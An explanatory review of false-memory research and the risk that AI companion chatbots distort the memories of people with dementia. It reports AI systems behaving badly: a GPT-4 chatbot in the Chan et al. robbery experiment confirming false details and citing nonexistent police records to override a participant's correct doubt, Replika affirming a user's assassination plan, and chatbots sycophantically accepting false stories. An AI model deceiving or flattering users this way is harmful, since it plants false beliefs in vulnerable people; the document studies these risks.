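# AI-induced false memories and the suggestibility of people with cognitive impairment

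## How false memories form and what dementia does to remembering

A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened in a materially different way. Everyone has some false memories. Most do no harm, and people often cannot tell them from true ones. Psychologists have studied how questions, remarks and pictures can produce false memories since the 1970s. Since 2024, researchers have run similar experiments with chatbots, in which healthy adults came to remember things they had not seen.

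Older people now also use chatbots and robots for company. A companion, here meaning a conversational AI system that someone uses for company over many sessions, may invite its user to reminisce, or talk about the past, often with photographs, music or objects as prompts. Some users have dementia, a decline in memory and thinking severe enough to interfere with everyday life. If a woman with dementia tells a companion that her brother came to her wedding, the system normally has to reply without being able to check. Whether its reply can change what she remembers depends partly on how human memory works in general and partly on her suggestibility, the degree to which a person's memory reports change under outside suggestion.

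### Remembering as reconstruction

Remembering an event is closer to rebuilding it than to replaying a recording. People combine what they noticed at the time with general knowledge of how such events go and with things they have heard, read or imagined since. The result is usually good enough, but a detail from after the event can become part of the memory, and the person may then report it as something they saw.

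Psychologists test for this in three steps. Participants first witness an event, usually on film. Some then receive misleading information about it in a question, a written account or another witness's statement, while a control group receives none. Finally, everyone takes a memory test about the event. The misinformation effect is the increase in false reports among the misled participants compared with the control group. The control group is needed because some people will say yes to a question about something they never saw, even if no one has misled them.

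Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. For some students, the question instead used "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped" or "contacted". Average estimates ranged from 31.8 miles per hour for "contacted" to 40.8 for "smashed". That difference alone does not prove that anyone's memory changed, because a student unsure whether to say 30 or 40 might have chosen based on the verb.

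In a second experiment, Loftus and Palmer looked for an error that would be harder to explain as the wording of a question swaying a guess about speed. They showed 150 students a film of a car crash, then asked 50 of them about the cars' speed using the word "smashed", asked another 50 using "hit", and did not ask the rest about speed. A week later, without showing the film again, they asked the students whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film had shown none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group (32%) said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group (14%) and six of the controls (12%). Students who had guessed a higher speed were more likely to report glass, which accounts for some of the difference. But among students with similar speed estimates, the "smashed" group still reported glass more often, by about 12 percentage points on average. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what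 people perceive during an event and what they learn about it afterwards can merge over time, until they can no longer tell which source a detail came from.

The word "smashed" exaggerates a crash that did happen. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Loftus (1975) went on to test questions that assumed something false. After 150 students watched a film of a car accident, half were asked how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road. The film showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of those students said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of those whose question hadn't mentioned it.

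Loftus ran another experiment to test whether participants had reported a barn merely because the word had stuck in their minds. One group answered questions that presupposed absent objects, a second answered neutral questions about the same objects ("Did you see a barn?"), and a third answered neither. A week later, when asked whether they had seen the objects, the three groups said yes 29.2%, 15.6% and 8.4% of the time, respectively. Merely mentioning the objects may therefore explain about a third of the increase in false reports, and presupposing that they were there may explain the rest.

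The same paper reports that students who had watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class later recalled an average of 8.85 if an earlier question had mentioned twelve, and 6.40 if it had mentioned four. Only a tenth of each group gave the suggested number, so for most people the suggestion shifted the estimate rather than replacing it. The paper also reports that true presuppositions affect what people remember. Of the students whose first question mentioned a real stop sign, 53% later reported seeing it, against 35% of the others. An accurate prompt from someone who was there can help a person remember, possibly in much the same way that an inaccurate one misleads them.

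Hundreds of studies have since followed this procedure. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a preprint meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, reports an average effect of 0.735 in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group means in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The average misled participant was therefore roughly three quarters of a standard deviation less accurate than the controls. Results vary so much between studies that the preprint suggests treating the effect as a family of related phenomena. *The history of an idea*, a historical review by Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), reports that the effect is stronger when the misleading information comes long after the event and when it is repeated. Both conditions are common in reminiscence, where the event may have happened sixty years ago and the same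 story may come up every week.

In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) examined how much of this effect is due to memory and how much to people giving the answer they think the experimenter wants. They showed participants a video of a car accident and gave some of them false statements about a traffic sign, supposedly from fellow witnesses. Misled participants chose the correct sign less often than controls. When the test offered four options instead of two and participants bet points on their confidence, the effect shrank but did not disappear, so the wish to comply seems to explain only part of it. The effect was absent when the misleading material came before the event. That fits the view that later information overwrites or blocks earlier information, although Wiechert and colleagues caution that the change of order could itself have produced the result.

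### Four errors that need separate names

The barn and the broken glass are changed details. The person did witness the event, and one feature of their account is wrong.

Implanting a memory of an entire event takes stronger and more personal suggestion than a leading question. In the best-known procedure, relatives supply true childhood stories, researchers add an invented one, such as getting lost in a shopping mall at about six, and the participant tries to recall each one over several interviews. Some participants come to remember all or part of the invented event. Loftus and colleagues also note that researchers can score such accounts as either false beliefs or false memories. A man who says "I suppose that must have happened" has accepted that the event occurred but does not yet remember it.

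Spontaneous false memories form without outside suggestion. Researchers usually study them with the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) procedure. Participants study a list such as "bed, tired, wake", and many of them later confidently remember "sleep", a related word that was not on the list. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* (Parks, Yonelinas and Wahlheim, 2026) reports that in some conditions people recognise the missing word as often as the words they studied. Similar errors occur outside this artificial setting. For example, someone who has been to many family Christmases may remember a tree at one that had none.

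A confabulation is a false statement that a person makes about their past or present without intending to deceive, usually after brain damage or disease. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* (El Haj, Colombel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a patient who says she spent the weekend at a friend's house when she was in hospital the whole time. People may confabulate in answer to a question or unprompted, and researchers disagree about the causes. Because the false content starts with the speaker, a listener who agrees with it has not planted it, though agreeing might still affect what happens to the story afterwards.

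In most of the studies that Loftus and colleagues review, people who accept misinformation are not especially prone to word-list errors, although a few studies have found a link. A high error rate on word lists is therefore weak evidence that a person, or a group of patients, is suggestible and at risk from leading questions.

### Source monitoring

Researchers explain false memories largely through source monitoring, the process of judging whether a remembered item came from the event itself, a later conversation, or imagination. Memories carry no labels showing their source. *Monitoring what is real*, which describes the framework that Marcia Johnson and her colleagues developed, explains that people infer a memory's origin from its features. For example, a news story remembered as a voice with no picture probably came from the radio. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights,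 sounds and surroundings, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them.

These are averages, and the inference can go wrong in either direction. A dull real event may leave few details in memory. An untrue event can come to resemble a real memory if someone has pictured it in detail, perhaps because a listener kept asking what the weather was like and who else was there. A person who then concludes that the event happened is making a reasonable judgement from misleading evidence.

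### Two theories of why the errors occur

Fuzzy-trace theory holds that an experience leaves two kinds of memory trace. A verbatim trace keeps exact details, such as a daughter's yellow raincoat on a particular afternoon, while a gist trace keeps the general meaning, such as a family day by the lake. In its account of the theory, *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory* notes that verbatim traces generally fade faster. While the verbatim trace lasts, a person can use it to reject an error ("no, it was raining, nobody swam"). Once it has faded, anything that fits the gist may seem true.

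Huan, Otgaar and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of false memory in healthy and pathological cognitive aging*, explain how the theory applies to suggestion. A false remark that fits the event strengthens the gist. The wording of the remark also leaves a new verbatim trace, which competes with the older, weaker trace of the event.

Activation-monitoring theory attributes false memories to two processes. First, reading "bed" and "tired" automatically activates associated words, so "sleep" is already partly active in memory when the test comes. The person must then judge whether "sleep" was on the list or came from their own associations, which is called source monitoring. A false memory forms when they wrongly judge that it was on the list. *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* describes source monitoring as controlled and mentally demanding, citing as evidence studies in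 which an explicit warning reduced errors. Mark Howe and colleagues apply the same idea beyond word lists in a related theory, which proposes that a misleading remark activates memories of the original event and becomes part of them.

The two accounts overlap considerably, and Huan and colleagues treat them as complementary because the strength of a shared meaning and the strength of word associations can vary independently. Under fuzzy-trace theory, people whose exact memory declines while their gist memory holds up should make more errors, especially ones that fit the theme of what happened. They should be less likely to accept a suggestion that clashes with that theme. Under activation-monitoring theory, errors should increase when associations still spread but the person becomes less able to check them, even if they took in the original event accurately.

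They also suggest different kinds of help. If the person has lost exact detail, a photograph or a diary entry might restore it. If the person is failing to check where a memory came from, it might help to ask "did you see that yourself, or did somebody tell you?", as long as they can still work out the answer.

### What changes in ageing, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease

Healthy ageing weakens some kinds of memory much more than others. General knowledge and vocabulary are usually well preserved. Parks and colleagues distinguish recollection, which is remembering details such as where and when something happened, from familiarity, which is the sense of having encountered something before. Recollection declines gradually with age, while familiarity stays largely intact. An older person may therefore correctly recognise a story but be unable to say whether they lived it or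 heard it last week.

Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable cognitive decline that leaves people largely able to live independently. Memory is often the main difficulty, though in some people it is attention, language or planning. MCI can have several causes. Some people with MCI later develop dementia, while others remain stable or improve.

Alzheimer's disease is a progressive brain disease and the most common cause of dementia. In its typical form, it damages the hippocampus and nearby regions early. These regions form new memories of events, so people first forget recent conversations. As the disease spreads, it also impairs language, judgement and the ability to manage daily life. People with Alzheimer's disease range from slightly forgetful to wholly dependent on others, so any general statement about "patients" is approximate.

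El Haj and colleagues single out two losses that bear on false memory. One is a loss of binding, the linking of an event to its place, time and source, so a patient may remember a face but not when or where she saw it. The other is a decline in the control processes that suppress irrelevant material during recall. As a result, a patient may skip a dose of medicine because she wrongly remembers taking it, or give money to a stranger whom she remembers as a close friend.

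Other abilities last longer. Gist memory is relatively well preserved, according to Huan and colleagues, and patients tend to retain emotional material better than neutral material. Memories from childhood and early adulthood often outlast recent ones for a time, which is one reason reminiscence suits people with dementia. But these preserved abilities do not always protect patients from false memories. El Haj and colleagues suggest that strong emotion, vividness and familiarity can lead a patient to mistake a false memory for a true one when the ability to check memories has weakened.

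Both theories imply that Alzheimer's disease should increase false memories, up to a point. A misleading remark, or the theme of a list or story, must leave some trace before it can distort memory. A patient who forgets the remark within minutes may therefore escape its effect, at least on a later test. El Haj and colleagues report a similar proposal for word lists, in which patients activate the missing word but its trace quickly vanishes. Severe memory loss could thus make a person easier to mislead in the moment but harder to mislead for long. Experiments are needed to show which effect is stronger.

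### How a language model produces a reply

A language model, the software behind a modern chatbot, is a large neural network trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. To reply, it calculates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is given the conversation so far, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Developers train the model further, often on people's ratings of its replies, to make helpful and courteous answers more likely. The basic procedure doesn't check sentences against the facts. Developers can attach a search tool or a store of notes about the user, but for a private event such as a family holiday in 1962 there is usually nothing to search. A sentence about sandcastles and a cold sea is a probable continuation whether or not the family ever went to the coast, and it reads as smoothly as a true one. Sycophancy,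 a language model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, is a separate fault. Training on ratings can encourage it, since people often prefer agreement to correction. An invented detail brings new misinformation into a conversation, as the barn did, whereas a sycophantic reply may only confirm what the user has already misremembered.

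## Three views of the risk

Writers on memory, technology and dementia care disagree about how much an AI's invented details or agreeable replies harm someone whose memory is failing. Some think AI companions endanger memories that are already weak. Sceptics answer that the experiments behind this concern prove less than people suppose. Others, mostly in dementia care, doubt that accuracy should come first. Much of the argument comes from related work by philosophers on psychosis and mourning, psychologists on eyewitnesses, and care specialists on conversation between people.

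### Companions endanger impaired memories

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) builds on a thought experiment that Andy Clark and David Chalmers described in 1998. Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, keeps what he needs to know in a notebook. He looks up the address of a New York museum in it, just as someone else would recall the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook functions as memory and therefore counts as part of Otto's memory. Osler treats this as a matter of degree. The more people use an aid, trust it and adapt it to themselves, the more of their remembering they do through it.

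She then gives Otto a chatbot that stores his past conversations. Like a notebook, it can contain mistakes, but it can also write new entries itself. When Otto asks for his favourite places in New York, it lists some real ones along with the "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist. Otto goes looking for it. Osler suggests that if the chatbot also generated a picture of him at the museum, he might come to remember a visit in some sensory detail.

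Chatbots also act as companions, and people rely on companions to check what is real. Osler gives the example of hearing a ringing noise and asking her partner whether he hears it too. When a couple recall a holiday together, they add details, correct each other, and treat agreement as a sign that things happened that way. Osler acknowledges that couples can also talk each other into a shared mistake. But a partner may object, whereas a chatbot usually takes the user's account as its starting point. She describes asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how to retrieve a fortune that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepted the story and suggested steps such as hiring a lawyer.

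Osler says that people then "hallucinate with" AI, a phrase she uses loosely for any false belief, memory or life story that a person and a system sustain between them. Her main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 told his Replika companion that he was an assassin, received approving replies, and went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow to kill the Queen. Chail had psychosis, and nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot. Osler calls it speculative to suggest that the companion helped turn his belief into action. The case also concerns a delusion and a plan more than a memory, so it illustrates how a chatbot's agreement might influence a person but does not show that agreement changes what people remember.

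Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a narrower argument about chatbots that imitate someone who has died in *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* (*Philosophy & Technology*, November 2026). She calls them interactive personality constructs of the dead, a term that Buben's *Digital Replacement of the Dead* (2025) applies both to systems trained on a dead person's emails and messages and to systems that people help to prepare before they die. *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), a SmarterArticles essay on Ward's paper, quotes her definition of mnemonic distortion as a harm in which a system's misrepresentations of the dead person become part of the user's memory of that person.

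Ward calls the mechanism boundary conflation. Such a system may repeat something the mother wrote, extend her opinions to a new subject, or make something up, all in the same voice. Ward compares this to a biography of an author whom the reader knows well. The reader accepts the unfamiliar passages because the familiar ones are right, and nothing marks the invented ones. She adds that people overestimate the accuracy of language models, think a source is more capable if it replies to them, and may think less clearly while grieving.

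She concedes that memory is reconstructive anyway, and that a sibling's account can also change how someone remembers a parent. According to SmarterArticles, she argues that these systems carry a distinctive risk because the user did not write the new material and cannot easily check it. She also holds that the risk depends on design. Osler is less hopeful. In remarks that SciTechDaily reported, she accepts that fact-checking and less sycophancy would help, but worries that systems which depend on people's own accounts of their lives cannot detect when those accounts should be challenged.

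Interviews with mourners give some support to Ward's account. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used simulations of the dead for at least a month. One woman showed her simulated grandmother a photograph, and the chatbot replied that the day had been windy and that the girl had wrapped her scarf round her grandmother's neck. The woman could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had invented it. Li and Lan describe a later stage of use in which real and generated memories mix. The study relies on users' own accounts, with no comparison group and often no record of what had really happened.

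The woman with the scarf was puzzled because she expected to remember such a day. A man who knows he has dementia has good reason to assume that he forgot it, so his insight into his illness may make a made-up event more believable. Ward's biography reader recognises the true passages, while a person with memory loss may recognise few of them and have less to check the rest against. The errors also concern the user's own life, including whether he has taken his tablets.

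Other differences make the danger smaller. Unlike a simulated grandmother, an ordinary companion does not speak as a witness, unless the user mistakes it for a relative. The user's real relatives may also be alive and able to correct the story.

Applied to companions and dementia, the argument has these steps:

1. A person with memory loss who talks to a companion often comes to do some of their remembering through it.
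2. The companion sometimes invents details of the person's past, and it often accepts and builds on the person's own mistakes.
3. Invented, inferred and recorded details arrive in the same friendly voice, which the person takes for that of someone who shares their past.
4. A person with impaired memory is less able than other people to reject the false details, but still retains them.
5. Companions therefore endanger the memories of the people who have most need of help with remembering.

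The argument depends on premise 4. Osler and Ward do not establish it, because Osler's main example is a person with psychosis and the users Ward discusses are mourners. Both halves of the premise must also hold for the same person, and a patient who soon forgets the false detail meets only the first half.

### The alarm outruns the evidence

In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that a decade of misinformation experiments had not shown that misleading people about an event damages their memory of it. They pointed out that people who never noticed a detail have to guess when asked about it, and will choose a suggested answer if they have been given one. Others may remember both the event and the suggestion, but trust the experimenter's version over their own.

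Suppose, for example, that 100 people watch a theft in which the thief handles a hammer. Of these, 40 remember the hammer and 60 never registered it. On a test that offers "hammer" or "screwdriver", the 60 guess and half of them are right, so 70 people answer correctly. Now suppose that all 100 first read an account that mentions a screwdriver. The 40 who remember the hammer still choose it. Of the other 60, 40 remember reading "screwdriver" and choose that, while 20 guess and 10 are right. The number of correct answers falls from 70 to 50, although the account damaged nobody's memory.

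McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test so that participants chose between "hammer" and "wrench", leaving out the tool named in the misleading account. If the account had left memories intact, the 60 people who did not remember the hammer would go back to guessing and the score would return to 70. If it had erased half of the 40 real memories, only 20 people would remember the hammer, 80 would guess, and the score would be 60. Across six experiments, misled participants chose correctly 37% of the time on the usual test, compared with 72% for controls. On the modified test the gap nearly disappeared, with misled participants at 72% and controls at 75%.

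Elizabeth Loftus and Hunter Hoffman replied in 1989 that the modified test misses the most interesting result, which is whether people come to sincerely believe they saw a screwdriver. The test can show whether the hammer has gone from memory, but the screwdriver is not among the answer choices. In 1990, D. Stephen Lindsay tested for sincere belief by truthfully warning participants that the account they had read was wrong and that they should not report anything from it. When he had made the event and the account hard to tell apart, some participants still reported the suggested details as things they had seen. Because they were trying not to use the account, they were unlikely to be deferring to it. In 1994, David Payne and colleagues pooled dozens of results from the modified test and found a small but reliable memory deficit after all.

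These replies support part of the original claim. Misleading information seldom seems to erase a memory, but it does lead some people to mistake what they heard for what they saw. The betting experiment by Wiechert and colleagues also suggests this. The distinction matters in practice for a person with dementia, because the right prompt might still bring back a surviving memory. But a woman who mistakenly tells her doctor that she has stopped taking a medicine may come to harm even if the true memory is intact.

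The sceptics raise a separate doubt about memories of whole events. In the "Lost in the Mall" study of 1995, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people a false story about getting lost as a child, and six of them (25%) later remembered it fully or in part. Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with 123 people and a preregistered analysis plan, and scored 35% as having a false memory.

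Alan Scoboria and colleagues (2017) tried to determine the rate of false memories by applying one scoring system to 423 transcripts from eight implantation studies. The raters looked for seven signs, including whether the person accepted the story, added to it, described images and said they remembered it. They classified 30.4% of cases as false memories and a further 23% as accepting the event to some degree. The false memory rate reached 46.1% when researchers included personal details in the suggestion, had people imagine the event, and showed no photograph of it. The last condition seems inconsistent with Osler's example of the generated picture, but a picture may leave less for the person to imagine.

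Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews reviewed the same kind of research in 2017 and came to a lower figure. They distinguished between believing that an event happened, having some experience of recollecting it, and being confident that the experience is a memory. On average, 47% of participants in implantation studies had some recollective experience of the false event, but only about 15% had what Brewin and Andrews thought was likely to be a full memory. They warned that an investigator's rating may not match what the participant would say. In 2024 they argued that some people whom the replication had counted recalled little of the suggested story, or may have been describing a real occasion when they got lost.

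Most of the difference between 15% and 30.4% comes from this choice of what to count. Robert Nash and colleagues replied to Brewin and Andrews that even 15% would be a serious problem, that the true figure is higher, and that false memories become richer and more common with each additional interview. The last point matters most for AI companions, which may return to the same story for months. However, the people in these studies were healthy adults who believed that a relative had vouched for the story, and a companion doesn't usually have a relative's authority.

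None of this earlier work on eyewitnesses and childhood events was about chatbots. But the recent experiments that prompted the alarm, such as the simulated witness interviews by Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, follow the misinformation procedure and inherit its difficulties. A sceptic can reason as follows:

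1. A wrong answer after a misleading remark may come from guessing, trust in the source or a wish to please, so it does not by itself show that a memory has changed.
2. When researchers test for those alternatives, much of the effect goes away.
3. Full memories of events that never happened are harder to create than the best-known figures suggest, and creating them usually takes a relative's apparent word and repeated interviews.
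4. The chatbot experiments tested healthy adults on recent events, which says little about old memories in people with dementia.
5. Relatives, care staff and television also mislead people, so companions deserve special alarm only if they do it more, or with more lasting results.
6. The evidence does not yet justify that alarm.

The sceptic's argument depends mostly on premise 1. If wrong answers after a chatbot's suggestion reflect guessing and politeness, they should largely disappear when someone the person trusts asks again in neutral words. If people hold to the false version, or describe it as something they saw, the sceptic's argument is much weaker. Premise 4 gives less support than it seems to, since a lack of studies with patients doesn't show whether the risk is low or high.

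### Comfort matters more than accuracy

People who work in dementia care often begin instead by asking what the conversation is for. A police officer interviewing a witness needs to know what happened, but a daughter looking through an album with her father wants his company, and wants him to enjoy himself and feel that he is still somebody. The afternoon can still go well if he misremembers which cousin was at which beach.

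This outlook owes much to the British psychologist Tom Kitwood, whose book *Dementia Reconsidered* (1997) argued that someone's standing as a person depends partly on how others treat them. Kitwood listed ordinary ways in which carers unintentionally undermine people with dementia. One was invalidation, the failure to acknowledge what the person feels and takes to be real. A carer who corrects every mistake may be accurate each time and still leave the person feeling foolish.

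A familiar example is the widow who asks when her husband will be home. If she is told that he died ten years ago, she may grieve as if hearing it for the first time, forget the conversation, and ask again a few hours later. The truth has then hurt her again without leaving her any better informed. A carer who says "you're missing him, tell me about him" acknowledges that she misses him, which is true, and says nothing false.

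Set out in order, the reasoning is:

1. Reminiscence in dementia care exists to give company, pleasure and a sense of identity, and a recollection can provide these even when some of its facts are wrong.
2. A false recollection often expresses a real feeling or need, such as the wish to be useful in a man who thinks he must collect his children from school.
3. Correction frequently fails to last, while the shame or grief it causes may outlive the memory of what someone said.
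4. An error that nobody will act on costs the person little if others leave it alone.
5. Where such a recollection comforts someone, a listener should therefore answer the feeling and let the facts be.

The reasoning depends entirely on premise 4, which is easiest to accept for someone in the later stages of dementia who recalls a childhood picnic that may never have taken place. It is much harder to accept for a person with MCI, who probably still manages her own money and medicines and may care a great deal whether her life story is true. The premise fails when a person recalls that her son has stolen from her. In that case, the emotional effect is a reason not to leave the story alone, because it frightens her and she may lose her son's company.

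Whether premise 4 holds also depends on what the listener does. They might let a mistake pass, agree with it, or add a new detail, such as strawberries at the picnic. Kitwood's list of harms included treachery, by which he meant using deception to distract or manipulate someone, so his approach doesn't give carers general permission to make things up. Ward raises a related problem for people who say they want only closeness, not information, from a simulation of the dead. As SmarterArticles summarises her argument, the system produces new claims whatever the user came for. A companion meant only to comfort could still invent details about a person's past.

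People who disagree about the risk can still agree that AI companions give comfort. One woman whom Li and Lan interviewed felt that talking to an AI version of her grandmother had deepened her memories of her. Osler thinks that companions may ease loneliness and shame, and that people who feel cut off from a shared world may find relief in a voice that shares their own. She thinks this comfort is part of what makes a false story hard to give up, while a carer may see it as the purpose of the visit.

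### The questions that divide them

1. **Do chatbots distort memory more than other sources of suggestion?** If a questionnaire or another person misleads people just as much, the sceptics are right to object to special alarm about companions, though companions could still do harm by talking to people more often.
2. **Are older adults easier to mislead than younger ones?** Companions reach many healthy older people, so the answer matters beyond those with a diagnosis.
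3. **Do people with Alzheimer's disease accept suggestions more readily, and do they retain them?** The case that companions endanger impaired memories needs a yes to both parts. If patients accept a suggestion and soon lose it, the danger lies mainly in what they do in the meantime.
4. **Does agreeing with a confabulation strengthen it?** If it does, the comforting reply has a price that its defenders have to count. If it does not, much of Osler's worry about agreement loses its force in dementia.
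5. **How often do real companions invent details, confirm mistakes and store them for later use?** Even a suggestible person is at little risk from a system that rarely does these things, and Ward's claim that the risk depends on design implies that products will differ.
6. **When comfort and accuracy conflict, which should give way?** Experiments can show what each costs, but the answer also depends on what the person values now, what they valued before the illness, and who else the error affects.
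7. **Can a companion respond warmly to a memory without vouching for it?** A good carer can often do this. If software can do it reliably too, people who fear for impaired memories and people who put comfort first have less to disagree about.

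## Do chatbots distort memory more than other sources of suggestion?

Chan and colleagues ran the most direct test of this question so far. They showed 200 adults a film of a robbery, asked some of them questions that assumed false details, and then tested what everyone remembered, much as Loftus had done with the barn. They also varied how the questions were asked. Some participants read them on a questionnaire, some got them from a chatbot with a fixed script, and some got them in conversation with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. This comparison could show whether talking to an AI misleads people more than reading the same questions on a form.

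### The robbery experiment

The participants came from Prolific, a website through which researchers recruit and pay volunteers. They watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera film of an armed robbery at a shop and could not pause it. To hide the study's purpose, the researchers told them it was about what happens when people view video coverage of a crime. The participants then rated their emotions, played Pac-Man for two and a half minutes, and were randomly assigned to one of four groups of 50.

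The control group answered no questions at this stage. The survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The false details in the other four were a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo.

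The scripted-chatbot group answered the same 25 questions one at a time in a chat window. The researchers introduced the program as an "AI police chatbot", and it moved on to the next question whatever the participant typed. The generative-chatbot group also answered these questions from an "AI police chatbot", but this one used GPT-4 to comment on their answers.

After another short break, everyone answered 25 follow-up questions, such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?", on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Five of these concerned the false details, and the researchers counted each answer above the midpoint on those five as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 participants answered the follow-up questions again. The table shows false memories as a share of answers to those five questions, with each group's difference from the control group in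 percentage points.

| Group | Immediately | Gap to control | After a week | Gap to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | – | 20.4% | – |
| Survey | 21.6% | 10.8 | 29.2% | 8.8 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 16.0 | 28.4% | 8.0 |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 25.6 | 36.8% | 16.4 |

These figures are shares of answers, though Chan and colleagues sometimes describe them as shares of users, writing for instance that the generative chatbot misled 36.4% of users. The 50 people in that group gave 250 answers about the false details, and 91 of those were wrong, an average of 1.82 per person. That average and the standard deviation (1.24) imply that at least two thirds of the group reported at least one false detail. An opinion piece in the Deccan Herald reported that about a third of the misled participants later recalled seeing the robbers arrive by car, but an average over five questions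 can't give the rate for one of them.

On the day itself, the generative chatbot produced more false memories than the survey (P = 0.012) and the scripted chatbot (P = 0.040), where P is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The result against the scripted chatbot depends on how the researchers correct for multiple comparisons. They made six comparisons between groups, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by luck. The reported values use a fairly lenient correction (Benjamini-Hochberg). Under the stricter one named in the methods section (Bonferroni), the difference between the two chatbots would no longer be significant.

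A week later, the generative group's false-memory rate had barely changed, which Chan and colleagues present as evidence that its false memories were stable. But the control group's rate had nearly doubled, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 25.6 points to 16.4. The generative group's rate had initially been 14.8 points above the survey group's. After a week it was 7.6 points above, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.148). The generative group's rate was also higher than the scripted chatbot group's, but not significantly so (P = 0.100). With fewer than 50 people in each group, these results are compatible with no lasting difference and also with a fairly large one.

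Nobody had misled the control group, so its errors probably increased partly because of ordinary forgetting, which leaves people guessing more. The first test may also have contributed. It asked all the participants whether they had seen a car, a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo, and Loftus had found in 1975 that merely mentioning an absent object in a neutral question increases later reports of it. The generative group's average number of errors stayed the same, but the errors themselves may have been different.

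Hedges' g allows a rough comparison with older studies, although their tests and delays vary. Calculated from the reported averages, the generative chatbot's effect was about 1.18 immediately and 0.70 after a week, and the survey's was about 0.63 and 0.39. The average across the 480 misinformation studies in the meta-analysis was 0.735. The generative chatbot therefore looks like an unusually strong source of misinformation on the first day and a fairly ordinary one a week later, while the survey's effect was below the older average both times.

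### What the researchers told the chatbot to do

The researchers instructed the generative chatbot to mislead participants. They told GPT-4 to assess each answer in no more than 60 words. If a participant gave the correct answer, or the false answer to one of the five misleading questions, it was to use phrases such as "in line with the evidence". If the participant disagreed, it was to use phrases such as "not consistent with what most people said". With a probability of 0.8, the instructions also included a request for further details of the event, and with a probability of 0.2, a request to stress how much the detail mattered.

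When one participant answered yes to the question about the camera and the car, the chatbot replied that this was correct. It said there had been a camera where the robbers dropped off the car, and that the camera had probably filmed their vehicle and possibly their faces. It also praised the participant's attention to detail. By the end of the reply, the participant had read about the car three times, twice in what seemed to be a police assessment.

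The chatbot asked another participant whether a customer had got down on the ground when the robber with the tattoo threatened him. The participant replied that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot said that this did not match "the records we have", that a tattoo would have been easy to miss, and that only a small percentage of people had noticed it. On the follow-up test, the participant reported having seen a tattoo.

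Chan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy was a critical factor in people's confidence in their false memories. This explanation fits the first exchange better than the second, in which the chatbot cited nonexistent records to contradict a person who correctly doubted the tattoo. A sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with that person. The experiment is better described as a test of deliberate deception. It shows how a chatbot can distort memory when someone sets it up to mislead, but not how often a companion chatbot would do so without that setup.

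### Conversation, repetition or authority?

The two chatbots asked the same questions under the same police label, but the generative one also repeated the false detail, confirmed wrong answers, added new particulars, claimed support from evidence and other witnesses, and responded to what the person had typed. Any of these differences could have produced the extra errors. Some of them work without AI, since psychologists already knew that repeated misinformation and confirming feedback from a human interviewer increase false memories.

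The scripted chatbot differed from the questionnaire mainly in its chat window and police label, and the difference between the two groups' results was well within the range of chance (P = 0.594). A chat format with an official-sounding label therefore seems to add little on its own. The feedback is a more likely cause, although the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the format.

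To find out, researchers would need a questionnaire that gives the same feedback as the generative chatbot. Whenever people gave a matching answer on the form, it could show them the chatbot's messages word for word. These people might plausibly make as many errors as the generative group, which would mean that the false confirmation is what matters and that a printed sheet could do the same damage. It is also plausible that they would make no more errors than the survey group, in which case something about the conversation itself would be to blame.

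Even that experiment would not show whether a chatbot misleads people more than a person does. That comparison would require a human interviewer who follows the same instructions. Loftus, who worked on the study, doesn't seem to think the method is unique to machines. In The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, she says that one of the most powerful techniques is to slip a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question, whether a human or an AI does it, and that giving people feedback on their answers will affect them.

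The nearest thing to a comparison between machines and people is a 2023 study by Huang, Cheng and Rajaram, in which a social robot gave people wrong information before a recognition test. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, 77% of the robot's false words later appeared as errors in people's memories, and the robot's influence was comparable to a human's. On this evidence, a machine misleads people about as well as a person who says the same things, but remembering a list of words is very different from remembering a robbery or a wedding.

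Sceptics also question whether the answers reflect memory at all. Wiechert and colleagues found that a wish to give the expected answer explains part of the ordinary misinformation effect, and a supposed police chatbot that cites records gives people more reason to comply than a form does. The retest partly answers this objection, because it took place a week later, without the chatbot, and asked what people had seen. However, someone who believed the police records could still answer yes without remembering any car. In Lindsay's 1990 experiment, a truthful warning that the misleading account was wrong helped to separate belief from memory, but the procedure of Chan and colleagues did not include such a warning.

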